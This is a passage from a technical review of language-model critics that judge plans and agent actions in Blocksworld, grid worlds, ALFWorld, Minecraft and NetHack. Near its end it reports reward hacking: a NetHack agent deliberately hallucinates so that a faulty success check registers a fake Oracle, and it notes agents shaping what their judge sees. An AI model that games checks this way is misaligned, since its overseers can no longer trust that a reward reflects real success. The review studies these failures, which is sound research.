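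Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave more exact instructions. Their critic, also a language model judging its own plans, gets the action rules in a formal planning language and must do the following for each action:

1. Take the action's preconditions from the rules.
2. Check whether they hold.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

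With the three-block plan above, the critic would have to write down after step 4 that B is no longer clear, just before that fact matters. The method caught this mistake in one of the paper's examples, where the plan put block b3 on block b2 and later tried to pick up b2. The critic rejected the plan because b2 wasn't clear. But it also incorrectly wrote that b2 wasn't on the table, so the written state can contain errors even when the verdict is right.

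Bohnet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The planner saw 16 solved examples and received up to ten rounds of criticism. Success rose from 49.8% without a critic to 85.5% with one, and to 89.3% when the model produced five critiques each round and the majority decided. With VAL in place of the critic, success was 91.5%.

They then removed parts of the method one after another and tested what remained on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. The planner alone solved about 56% of these.

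| Critic | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Rules, three-step instruction, worked examples, five votes | 84.6% |
| The same with two votes | 84.5% |
| The same with a single verdict | 79.7% |
| Worked examples removed | 79.5% |
| Rules removed as well | 74.4% |
| Three-step instruction removed as well | 64.0% |
| Only a request to verify the plan by chain of thought | 57.5% |

The setup in the last row is close to what Stechly and colleagues had tried, and it brought almost no improvement. Most of the gain came from making the critic go through every action and write out the state. The rules added about five points, but Gemini had probably already learned them from Blocksworld examples in training. They may matter more in a less familiar environment.

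Two votes did as well as five because a tie counts as a rejection, so both critiques have to approve the plan. This rule is sensible for this critic because its false negatives were very rare, while its false positives accumulated from round to round, as expected from the formula above.

The wording of the prompt and the notation of the problems account for much of the improvement, though the model matters too. Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the earlier prompts, giving the planner one solved example. With problems in the formal language, the critic raised success from 40.3% to 47.3% without step-by-step reasoning and from 39.2% to 65.0% with it. With problems in plain English, the increases were from 18.5% to 19.2% and from 20.3% to 29.7%, respectively. Results also varied by model. Under the new method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8%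 to 64.2%, while the much smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve in Blocksworld.

How close the critic comes to VAL depends on the type of problem. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Mini-Grid, a robot uses keys to get through rooms.

| Problems | No critic | Gemini as critic | VAL as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
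| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

In Mystery Blocksworld, the critic did as well as VAL, within the margin of error. The planner limited the system there, because it seldom found a valid plan for any critic to accept. With up to seven blocks, the critic scored 13 points lower than VAL. Longer plans are a likely cause, because the critic has to work out a new state after each action. A critic that updates the state correctly 99% of the time has only an 82% chance of tracking 20 actions without a mistake.

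These results refute the claim that language models can't usefully criticize their own plans, but not the advice Stechly and colleagues drew from their experiments, which was to use a sound verifier wherever one exists. Bohnet and colleagues reply that such a verifier is unrealistic for most tasks of interest, such as planning holiday trips and scheduling meetings. That is fair, but their best critics had the same formal rules that VAL needs, so VAL could have checked the plans exactly. A language model critic would be justified where the rules exist only in prose, but the gains were much smaller when the problems were in plain English.

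Models can also be trained to follow the same procedure. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trained models to check preconditions and apply effects one action at a time, and up to 94% of their plans in standard domains were valid.

### Reasoning models as plan checkers

All the critics discussed so far predate the spread of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models are well suited to checking a short plan against written rules. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a simplified version of the plan-checking task from *PlanBench* (2022), a planning benchmark that includes Blocksworld. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, gave the right verdict on 99.59% of plans. GPT-4o was right on 80.37% and rejected about a third of the valid plans.

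Smaller models with public weights have improved too. In Kokel and colleagues' benchmark, a model reads a plan from one of 13 domains and has to find the one action that is impossible. The early reasoning model o1-mini found it 78% of the time. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.1% for Qwen3.5-27B, and 96.2% with a memory of earlier attempts. The task is easier than a critic's in one respect, because every plan contains an impossible action and so the model can't mistakenly approve a bad plan.

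Qwen3.5-27B did worse on the separate skills that plan checking seems to require. It correctly listed all the effects of an action 76.2% of the time, and all the possible actions in a state 39.2% of the time. The scoring explains part of this, because one missing item makes the whole answer wrong, while a plan checker needs only the facts that later actions depend on. But a critic that has to say what the agent could have done instead would need to be able to list the possible actions.

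Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the Qwen3.5 models' internal activations to predict whether a proposed answer was right. On questions about an action's effects, the classifier was correct 88% of the time. In 45% of cases, it was correct when the model's own judgement was wrong. The models often seem to represent the right state without using it in the answer, which may be why instructions to write that state out help so much.

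Ramani and colleagues had GPT-5 translate plans into a formal model for a sound program to check, and got worse results than from GPT-5's direct verdicts. The translation was unusable for 6.87% of plans, and accuracy on the rest was 95.89%. Some translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to work through the possible states, and its score for finding the impossible action fell from 93.1% to 55.4%. A sound program's answer is guaranteed to be right only for the rules and state that the language model wrote down.

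Disguised names still caused trouble for some reasoning models, at least as planners. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) renamed the parts of Blocksworld to confuse the model. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 40% of the renamed problems, and 64% when it first translated the names back into ordinary ones. The same step raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 33% to 55%.

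*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports this result on standard problems, though the models' plans still come without a guarantee of validity. Plan checking in Blocksworld is therefore close to solved for strong models that are given the rules and the starting state. Working agents often have to look up the state first. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models, including the small and by then old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on 50 planning tasks with hidden formal rules. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan from a full description. When agents had to act step by step and could request the current state at any time, the best solved 40%. The agents changed the state far more often than they checked it, and most failed runs ended with an impossible action. Adding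 a critic to the basic agent didn't help.

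## Feedback on moves in grids, households and a robot arm

A plan checker judges a complete plan, but an agent in training usually needs feedback on its next move. Li and Zhong tested critics on this single-move feedback in six environments where a program can compute the right answer. They measured the critics' mistakes but didn't train an agent on the feedback to see how those mistakes would affect its learning.

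| Environment | Task | What the critic reads |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | Cross a 4-by-12 grid without stepping off a cliff | Coordinates and rules |
| Door Key | Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach a goal | A small map in keyboard characters, or an image |
| Four Rooms | Reach a goal through gaps in the walls | A larger map in keyboard characters |
| ALFWorld | Do a household chore, such as putting a chilled potato in the microwave | Text about what the agent has seen so far |
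| HierarchyCraft | Gather materials and craft tools to get a diamond | A list of the agent's possessions and the items in view |
| Robomimic | Lift an object with a simulated robot arm | Coordinates of the gripper and the object, or an image |

### Computing the right answer

The answer key comes from an optimal policy. $Q^*(s, a)$ is the total reward an agent gets if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on. The best action is the one with the highest $Q^*$.

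Suppose the agent in Cliff Walking is at row 0, column 4, counting from the top left. The goal is at (3, 11), and the cliff takes up columns 1 to 10 of row 3. The agent needs at least ten steps: seven to the right and three down, the last of them in column 11. If every step costs one point and bumping into the edge leaves the agent where it was, its four moves compare like this:

| Move | Next square | Steps still needed | $Q^*$ |
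|---|---|---|---|
| Down | (1, 4) | 9 | −10 |
| Right | (0, 5) | 9 | −10 |
| Up | (0, 4) | 10 | −11 |
| Left | (0, 3) | 11 | −12 |

The table settles the correct answer for four of the five types of feedback.

- Yes/no: is this the best action? The answer is yes for down and right.
- Preference: which of two actions is better? Down beats left. (Li and Zhong left out ties, such as down against right.)
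- Action advice: what should the agent do? Down and right both count as correct.
- Goal advice: which state should come next? Here, (1, 4) or (0, 5).

The fifth type, correction, applies only to the robot arm. The critic's suggested change to a movement counts as right if it is close enough to the change an expert policy would make.

One critic misjudged this square. When asked whether down was the best action, it said no, because moving down "doesn't shorten the path" and the agent should first get to the safe column. Li and Zhong attribute this partly to the caution near cliffs mentioned earlier, but the critic also miscounted the steps, so at least part of the error was factual.

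### Accuracy by environment

Li and Zhong tested four text models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the reasoning models QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. Here are the percentages of correct answers for the larger Llama and R1.

| Environment | Yes/no: Llama 70B, R1 | Preference: Llama 70B, R1 | Action advice: Llama 70B, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 73, 98 | 77, 100 | 73, 100 |
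| Door Key | 75, 100 | 75, 98 | 44, 99 |
| Four Rooms | 69, 81 | 66, 75 | 42, 78 |
| ALFWorld | 74, 76 | 67, 83 | 83, 83 |
| HierarchyCraft | 85, 91 | 51, 89 | 61, 78 |
| Robot arm | 50, 46 | 67, 56 | 0, 0 |

The yes/no scores overstate the critics' ability. Most available actions aren't optimal, so a critic can score well by rejecting everything. In ALFWorld, R1 recognized only 15% of the optimal actions, and a third of the actions it approved weren't optimal. These figures imply that about a quarter of the tested actions were optimal, so a critic that rejected everything would have scored about 75%, almost the same as R1.

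In early tests, Li and Zhong asked critics whether an action was good or bad, and the critics approved many actions that were useful but not optimal. Asking whether it was the best possible action produced far fewer false positives. In *CLOSER-VLN* (2026), a study of aerial navigation, an untrained critic trusted wrong moves far too readily, and fine-tuning made it catch many more of them.

The smallest model was also strongly biased toward whichever action came first. In ALFWorld, Llama 8B was right 76% of the time when the better action was the first option and 23% when it was the second. For Llama 70B, the figures were 69% and 64%. (The printed table's labels are reversed, since only this reading fits the text and the overall accuracies.) Asking twice with the order reversed exposes this bias but can't improve the critic's judgement.

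### A bigger map

R1 was nearly perfect in Door Key and much weaker in Four Rooms, even though Four Rooms has no key or door and the critic sees the whole map in both. The obvious difference is size, since Li and Zhong's sample maps are 5 by 5 squares for Door Key and 19 by 19 for Four Rooms. The critic receives the map as one long string, so in the larger one the square directly above the agent is 20 characters back. To judge a turn, the critic has to find the right gap in the walls and compare routes through it. Size is a plausible explanation for the weaker result, but Li and Zhong didn't test it by varying size alone.

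Misreading the agent's direction was a common mistake, but rotating the maps so that the agent always faced upwards lowered R1's yes/no accuracy in Door Key from 100% to 76% and its preference accuracy from 98% to 70%. Its action advice stayed nearly perfect.

### Hidden objects

In one ALFWorld example, the agent needs a potato and has just opened the fridge, which contains an egg, a lettuce and a pan. The critic must say whether it is better to go to countertop 2 or close the fridge. If the agent hasn't seen a potato yet, the answer may depend on where the potato is, which the critic can't know. Li and Zhong count an action as optimal if it can still lead to the goal in as few steps as the planner needs, so the answer key relies on information the critic doesn't have.

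This could account for some of R1's rejections. Suppose the potato is equally likely to be in any of ten places. Each place has only a 10% chance of being the right one to visit next, so a critic that reasons perfectly should answer no to all ten. It would be right nine times and reject the only optimal move. An agent that learned from those answers would have no reason to search anywhere. For a search, a critic should probably judge whether a move is sensible given what the agent has seen, and the answer key should be computed from the same information.

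Hidden objects can't explain every mistake in ALFWorld. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model learned to predict the results of actions there and a much larger model scored its predictions. The larger model gave high scores to some predictions that showed no real understanding of the relevant dynamics.

### The robot arm

Text models did worst with the robot arm. Their yes/no accuracy was 46% to 51%, mostly because they almost always answered no. The two reasoning models recognized almost none of the correct movements. Action advice was right at most 1% of the time. Corrections were right 3% to 12% of the time, no better than picking at random from the eight choices in the sample prompt.

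Li and Zhong attribute this to continuous space. In a grid, "one square down" has an exact result. The arm can move by any amount in three directions, and the critic has to calculate where the gripper will end up. Li and Zhong counted a movement as correct if it was within 0.28 of the expert's, because larger random errors began to make the arm fail. A critic therefore has to judge the size of a movement correctly as well as its direction.

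The critics' errors may also come from the text they received. In Li and Zhong's sample prompt, the gripper is at height 0.829 and the object at 0.820, so the object is slightly lower. A later line gives the object's position relative to the gripper as +0.009, which would put it higher. The prompt also describes the numbers in each action as the "resulting" position, although they specify a movement. If they were positions, every action on the list would send the gripper far below the object. A version written from the gripper's point of view places the object 0.82 below the gripper, but that number appears to be the object's height coordinate, not a distance.

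The four VLMs judged preferences correctly from images 70% to 82% of the time, compared with 55% to 67% for the text models. Li and Zhong conclude that a picture of the arm is easier to interpret than a list of coordinates. That may be true, but the image prompt also explained which way the gripper moves for positive and negative numbers, and the sample text prompt didn't. In Door Key, where text can describe the scene precisely, images gave worse results. OpenAI's o4-mini gave correct action advice 43% of the time from an image, and weaker VLMs often misread the agent's direction or overlooked walls.

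A single picture can also leave out what the critic needs, as it did with the robot hand and the ball. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes the same limit for a robot task filmed by a fixed camera. The same work tested what wrong preferences do to learning, using labels with deliberately added errors. The robot received a true reward for success, and the preferences only determined a function $\Phi$ that rates states. Each step then earned a bonus of

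$$\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) .$$

Over a whole attempt, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the first and last terms, so with the usual convention that $\Phi$ is zero at the end, they can't change which policy is best. Even when every label was wrong, the robot still learned, and it learned better than with the success reward alone. This protection depends on having a true reward, which is often what the critic was meant to replace.

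### Rules, history, examples and questions

Li and Zhong gave the critics four kinds of help: a description of the dynamics, a record of earlier actions and their results, worked examples, and guiding questions such as "What is your current goal?" These kinds of help worked unevenly in HierarchyCraft, which has 201 actions and a long list of recipes. The figures are percentages of correct action advice.

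| Critic | No help | Rules | History | Worked examples | Guiding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 58 | 30 | 45 | 63 | 37 |
| Llama 70B | 61 | 65 | 64 | 68 | 63 |
| QwQ | 65 | 78 | 84 | 52 | 73 |
| R1 | 78 | 80 | 88 | 84 | 78 |

History helped the reasoning models more than the rules did, perhaps because it shows only the rules that have mattered so far. For preferences, the rules raised Llama 70B's score from 51% to 83%, and worked examples raised it to 93%.

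The largest gains from describing the dynamics came in Cliff Walking, where R1's action advice went from 58% to 100% correct. However, the version without the dynamics also left out the location of the cliff. The cliff rules out an otherwise good move on 12 of the 37 squares where the agent can stand. Without the description, R1 was wrong on about 15 squares, so the missing layout could explain most of its errors. Door Key is a cleaner test because the critic is given the map either way. Explaining the actions there raised R1's score from 87% to 99%.

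With images, history helped most. It raised the 32-billion-parameter version of the VLM Qwen 2.5 from 52% to 72% on Door Key preferences, and the largest version from 4% to 62% on yes/no questions about the robot arm. Random answers would score much higher than 4%, so something systematic had gone wrong. The answer format may have been the problem, since Li and Zhong marked malformed answers as errors. Guiding questions mostly made the VLMs worse in Door Key.

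To avoid some mistakes, critics need a tool rather than a better prompt. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), critics compared paths through a grid by how often each visited a goal square. Several small Qwen models did badly because they couldn't count the visits. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 test pairs correctly, and in the published sample it counted the visits with a short Python program.

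### A landed spacecraft described as "still flying"

A text critic relies on a person or a program to describe the scene. *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models* (2024), an earlier paper co-written by Zhong, lists as a limitation its assumption that the description is accurate. Yu's *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports what happened when a description was wrong.

Yu had two Gemini 3.5 models judge attempts in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. A program described each attempt in words and numbers, and the models scored the descriptions, compared them in pairs or ranked them. The weaker model's rankings agreed with the true reward on 64% of pairs, compared with 57% for its scores. The stronger model's rankings agreed on 66%, compared with 55% for its scores.

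In the first run, the program described every attempt that reached the time limit as "still flying". In 76% of the timeouts that Yu examined, the craft was standing still on both legs. Yu corrected the wording and predicted that accuracy would improve, but accuracy didn't measurably change.

The critics may have ignored the phrase because the descriptions also included physical measurements. The phrase couldn't matter much in comparisons that involved a crash, since a crash is worse than either flying or standing.

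A third possibility is that the answer key hid the improvement. LunarLander gives a landing bonus only when the craft has come to rest, so a craft whose engines are still firing slightly doesn't get it. The critics' instructions didn't mention this rule. A critic that mistakes such a craft for one still in the air will choose the one at rest, which matches the answer key. Correcting that mistake leaves the critic with less basis for choosing, because both craft are standing on the pad. The correction could therefore make the critic's reading of the scene more accurate without raising its agreement with the key. On pairs of this kind, both critics agreed with the key only 62% to 66% of the time.

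Yu trained no policy on the "still flying" text, so the result doesn't show that errors in a description are harmless in training. A separate experiment trained policies on a critic's rankings, with an added requirement to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the critic preferred the left landing in 98% of test pairs. But the descriptions omitted speed and leg contact, so the critic couldn't tell a near-landing from a violent impact. Almost every comparison early in training is between two crashes, and all five policies crashed in every attempt.

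Yu then added the missing facts. The critic's accuracy on clearly different crashes rose only from 74% to 78%, but the new policies landed in 27% of attempts, crashed in 30% and ran out of time in the rest. With comparisons computed from the true objective, policies landed in 92% of attempts. A change that barely improves a critic's measured accuracy can thus make a large difference to a policy if it affects the comparisons the policy needs at that stage.

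### Newer models and spatial layout

The models in Li and Zhong's study date from 2025 or earlier. In *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested slightly newer critics with true/false questions about images. The correct answer was "true" for half the questions. On mazes, GPT-5 scored 50.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.0%, while people scored 99.7%. On FrozenLake, a grid of ice with holes in it, the two models scored 74.3% and 80.4%, while people scored 100%.

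*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) suggests that models struggle with mazes partly because they misread the image. It tested models on solving mazes, not on judging moves. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of the mazes from images and 90% when given a correct text grid instead. GPT-5.5 solved 96% from images alone, so the strongest models had largely overcome the problem on mazes of ordinary size.

Small critics are still unreliable. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B to break a judgement into separate questions. Its accuracy on the maze questions from Zhang and colleagues rose from 42.0% to 46.6%, still below chance. Liu and colleagues found that critics became more reliable when they could compare an image with another showing the correct state, but this is practical only where somebody can supply that second image.

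A strong critic can also notice that something is wrong without identifying it. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took spoken-style guidance for blind and low-vision people, including walking directions, planted an error in each answer, and had models judge the answers. Even with two guesses, GPT-5.4 named the right type of error only 52.6% of the time. It did better at choosing between a good answer and a faulty one, preferring the good answer in 65.4% of pairs regardless of which came first.

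Long histories remain difficult even in text. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave models a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events, and asked for the final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol got every cell right in 95% of cases after one event and in 13% after 64. A critic rarely needs every cell to judge a move, and after 16 events most of the model's wrong grids had at most five errors. The location of those errors matters, because one misplaced wall next to the agent is enough to make a good move look bad.

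## Critics in Minecraft and NetHack

A critic can sometimes judge a task from its end state alone. Minecraft is a video game set in a world of blocks, where players gather materials and craft tools from them. If the task was to craft a pickaxe and the player now has one, the critic hardly needs to know what happened earlier. Other tasks leave only indirect evidence, so the critic has to know which signs show that a given task was done.

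### Judging a fight by the contents of a bag

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built an agent that explores Minecraft by writing programs. It runs on GPT-4, which at the time could only read text, and it involves no further training of the model. Separate calls to GPT-4 do different jobs:

1. One call proposes a task that suits the agent's progress, such as killing a zombie.
2. Another writes a JavaScript program for the task, and the game runs it.
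3. A third acts as the critic. It returns a verdict and, after a failure, some advice.
4. If the verdict is failure, GPT-4 rewrites the program with the help of the advice, any error messages and the game's chat log. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
5. If the verdict is success, the program goes into a library of skills.

Whenever GPT-4 writes a new program, it sees the five most relevant skills from the library and can build on them. A false positive can therefore make a program that doesn't work part of later ones. A false negative discards a working program and uses up another round.

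After the program runs, the critic receives a description of the agent's surroundings, position, health, hunger, equipment and inventory, and the contents of any chests. It also gets the task and some general tips on how to do it. Wang and colleagues left out nearby creatures and blocks seen earlier because they considered them useless for judging whether the task was complete. In their published algorithm, the critic doesn't get the program, the error messages or the chat log. The only inventory it gets is the final one, so it can't determine what the agent was carrying before the attempt.

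The critic therefore has to infer events from their effects, and the prompt includes worked examples of this. In one, the task is to kill a zombie, and the correct answer is that the agent succeeded, because its inventory contains a piece of rotten flesh, which zombies drop. In another, the task is to eat something, and a full hunger bar counts as proof that the agent ate.

How good is rotten flesh as evidence? By Bayes' rule, the odds of a kill after seeing flesh are

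$$\frac{P(\text{kill} \mid \text{flesh})}{P(\text{no kill} \mid \text{flesh})} = \frac{P(\text{flesh} \mid \text{kill})}{P(\text{flesh} \mid \text{no kill})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{kill})}{P(\text{no kill})} .$$

If the agent started with no flesh and had no other way to get some, the first denominator is close to zero and the flesh is nearly conclusive evidence. If it was already carrying flesh from an earlier fight, both probabilities in that fraction are 1 and the flesh provides no evidence. Voyager's agent can carry old flesh for a long time, since it keeps its inventory even when it dies. The hunger rule has the same weakness, because an agent that was never hungry also has a full bar.

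Wang and colleagues partly worked around their critic's limits. They told GPT-4 not to propose tasks that require looking at the screen to verify, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a certain size. In the prompt for writing programs, they also explained that the check would depend on the final inventory.

Removing the critic reduced the number of different items Voyager found by 73%, more than removing either of the other two kinds of feedback. The critic was therefore valuable, but the drop doesn't measure its accuracy. Without a critic, Voyager wrote four versions of every program, even if the first one worked, so 160 rounds were enough for only 40 tasks. Voyager normally found 63 different items in that many rounds. A fairly inaccurate critic might have recovered much of the loss by ending some tasks early.

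Wang and colleagues mention one kind of error, in which the critic sometimes failed to recognize spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. They don't report how often this happened. This is a false negative, and it comes from a missing rule of the game. The critic had information about the string, but the prompt included only the rule for zombies and no equivalent for spiders.

Adding a rule that treats string as evidence of a killed spider would fix this error but could cause the opposite one. The agent collected string in all three published runs, and as long as it kept some, a critic with this rule could approve any later spider hunt, even if the agent killed no spider. A current model would probably know that spiders drop string without being given the rule, but it still couldn't work out from its knowledge of Minecraft what was in the agent's inventory before the attempt.

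### Inventory changes, screenshots and logical rules

*ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing inventory. Its critic sees what the Minecraft agent held before and after each attempt, along with nearby creatures and the chat log, and is told to judge by the changes. The agent runs on smaller open models and chooses from 223 ready-made skills, so a wrong verdict can't add a bad program to its library.

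The more detailed instructions partly undo this. A crafting task counts as done if the item is in the current inventory or equipment. A mining task counts as done if the item is there *or* if there is more of it than before. An old pickaxe therefore still passes for a new one. (That's harmless if the agent only needs to have a pickaxe, and less so if it needs another log.)

The critic may use the chat log as evidence of failure but never of success. This is a good rule, because the agent's own programs write much of the log. One sample program from the Voyager paper calls a function that mines *up to* eight blocks of stone, then, without counting them, prints that it has mined eight. It is unknown how much the extra information helped Odyssey's critic, because Liu and colleagues tested the system without the planner and without the skill library, but not without the critic.

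A critic also can't tell much from an inventory about what an agent has built. Wang and colleagues had people judge a few of Voyager's buildings. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) instead used GPT-4o, which can read images, as the critic and added a screenshot from the agent's point of view to its input. They asked the agent to build each of five structures ten times and checked the critic's verdicts by hand.

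| Structure | Successes according to the critic | Successes according to the manual check |
|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 | 7 |
| Wall | 2 | 2 |
| Stairs | 6 | 6 |
| Portal | 1 | 1 |
| Pyramid | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

The critic wrongly accepted only two of 32 failed attempts, but both were pyramids, so half of the pyramids it accepted were wrong. The pyramid has three square layers of 36, 16 and 4 blocks. Smyth and Suglia don't explain the two errors. Blocks may have been missing on the far side, which a single picture from the ground wouldn't show.

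The agent also chooses where to stand for the picture. According to Smyth and Suglia, it sometimes chose badly, and it often ignored an instruction to move when something blocked the view. An example in the critic's prompt rejects any structure that isn't visible, which guards against false positives but also leads the critic to reject some good builds. No policy learned from these verdicts. If one did, it would control what its judge sees, as the robot hand did when it hovered between the camera and the ball.

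Checking a pyramid of known size didn't require a screenshot. The software that controls the agent can look up the block at any position, so a short program could compare the 56 blocks with the plan. A critic with a screenshot makes more sense for a request like "build a nice house", which doesn't specify where each block goes. Screenshots made no clear difference on ordinary gathering tasks. The agent needed an average of 25 rounds to get an iron pickaxe without them and 27 with them, and it succeeded in two of three runs either way.

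Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LOGICGUARD*, gave their critic a different task. It reviews a finished attempt and writes rules that restrict what the agent may do from then on. Its view of the game is a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has a wooden pickaxe. It has to write the rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. For example:

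$$G(\text{has wooden pickaxe} \Rightarrow X(\lnot\,\text{craft wooden pickaxe}))$$

$G$ means "at every moment", $X$ means "at the next moment" and $\lnot$ means "not". Under one rule, an agent that has a wooden pickaxe may not craft another. An ordinary program checks every action the agent proposes and blocks any that break the rules.

With this critic, the average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell about 21%, from 45.5 to 35.8, and the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%. A second agent, which had explored without ever making even a wooden tool, mined a diamond in all five of its runs when given the critic's rules. These samples are small, but part of the method is well grounded because the critic draws some of its rules from the game's own error messages.

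The checking program enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. Gokhale and colleagues therefore delete any rule that has blocked the agent too many times. This frees the agent from a mistaken rule, but it could also remove a correct one if the agent keeps trying to break it.

The critic can only write rules about facts on its list. For Minecraft, the researchers chose the facts by hand. For a set of 100 simulated household tasks, a program generated most of the facts, and the most common cause of failure was that they weren't expressive enough. If four plates have to go into four boxes, one in each, there are 24 correct arrangements. The list has a separate fact for each plate in each box, which makes the rule very hard to write. Even so, the agent completed 72 of the household tasks with the critic and 47 without it. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the critic worked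 only on failed tasks, up to twice each.

### Motif's reward from game messages

None of these Minecraft agents changed its weights in response to a verdict. *MOTIF* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) did train agents on a critic's judgements, in NetHack, a notoriously hard dungeon game drawn in keyboard characters, with a new dungeon every time. About 10% to 20% of its screens include a short message, such as "The door opens." The critic judged only these messages, without access to the map.

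The critic was Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 500,000 pairs of messages from another agent's games, it chose the message that suggested better play, or neither. A reward model trained on these choices, as in the 2017 work on human preferences, gave each message $m$ a number $r(m)$. A new agent then learned to play from this reward, either alone or together with the game's own reward.

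Klissarov and colleagues adjusted the reward before the agent used it. Messages in the lower half of the ranking earned nothing. Every other message earned

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^3} ,$$

where $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current game. The second appearance is worth an eighth of the first, and the third a twenty-seventh.

The division mattered because the critic was wrong about what the agent could do. Llama encouraged the agent to pick up and use weapons and armour, which is sound advice for a human player, but in this version of the game the agent had no actions for handling such objects. Without the division, the agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing goals it could never achieve.

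Llama also misread some messages. In one published comparison, it preferred "There is a staircase up here" partly because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although this one leads up. The preference was still reasonable because the message also mentioned a helmet. In another comparison, Llama took "It's solid stone", which appears when the agent bumps into a wall, to mean that the agent was standing on a stone floor. The other message was empty, and Llama sensibly chose neither.

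Despite such mistakes, an agent that learned from this reward alone got a higher game score than an agent that learned from the score itself. It also behaved more like a person. Each player starts with a pet, and killing the pet earns points. The agent that learned from the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the agent that learned from Llama's preferences.

### The hallucinated Oracle

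One of the hardest tasks in NetHack research is to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent receives 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing for getting closer. No earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. With the game's reward and Llama's combined, Motif's agent succeeded about 30% of the time. But when Klissarov and colleagues looked at how it played, they found that it almost never went past the first level. It did this instead:

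1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse.
3. It began to hallucinate. In this condition, the game displays monsters as other characters, for instance as a yeti.
4. It looked for a monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked.
5. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually appeared as the Oracle.
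6. The task's success check registered an Oracle next to the agent and paid out the reward.

The success check made the mistake here. It is a piece of ordinary code in the research version of the game, and it went by how the neighbouring character appeared. It took no account of the hallucination, although the status line at the bottom of the screen showed "Hallu". Llama had no part in the verdict, since it had compared its messages before the agent began training and never judged whether anyone had found the Oracle. (In other games, the false positives came from the learned reward itself, which paid agents for instructions they hadn't carried out.)

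A reward computed inside a simulator is usually treated as ground truth. But this one depended on how a character looked, as a VLM's judgment of a camera image does, and the agent could change how the character looked without changing which character was there.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, include the case in a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. They describe the agent as seeking out hallucinations "to feign success". That description fits the outcome, but the agent didn't need to intend any deception, since it got the same reward for an imaginary Oracle as for a real one. They also argue that exploits and genuine discoveries come from the same process, because reinforcement learning keeps whatever earns a high reward, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

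### Misalignment by composition

Agents that learned from the game's reward alone never found the trick. Their success rate on the task was zero, so they had nothing to learn from. Llama's preferences rewarded exploring, fighting and making progress, and an agent with those skills can live long enough to meet a yellow mold. The highly rated messages include two prompts about eating a corpse, which may also have helped, though Klissarov and colleagues don't test this. Once the agent had stumbled on a hallucinated Oracle, the game's reward outweighed Llama's. The researchers multiplied the game's points by 10 and Llama's by 0.1 when combining them, so one Oracle was worth 500, while a well-rated message typically brought a fraction of a point.

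Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because each reward leads to acceptable behaviour when the agent learns from it alone, but the combination doesn't. The name fits what they observed, but it somewhat understates the flaw in the success check, which would have rewarded any agent that hallucinated beside the right monster. The agents that learned from the check alone weren't good enough to discover this, but a stronger agent might have done so without Llama's help. A more knowledgeable critic wouldn't have closed the loophole. On a different task, reaching the third level, larger versions of Llama produced more successful agents, and a more capable agent is, if anything, more likely to discover a faulty check.

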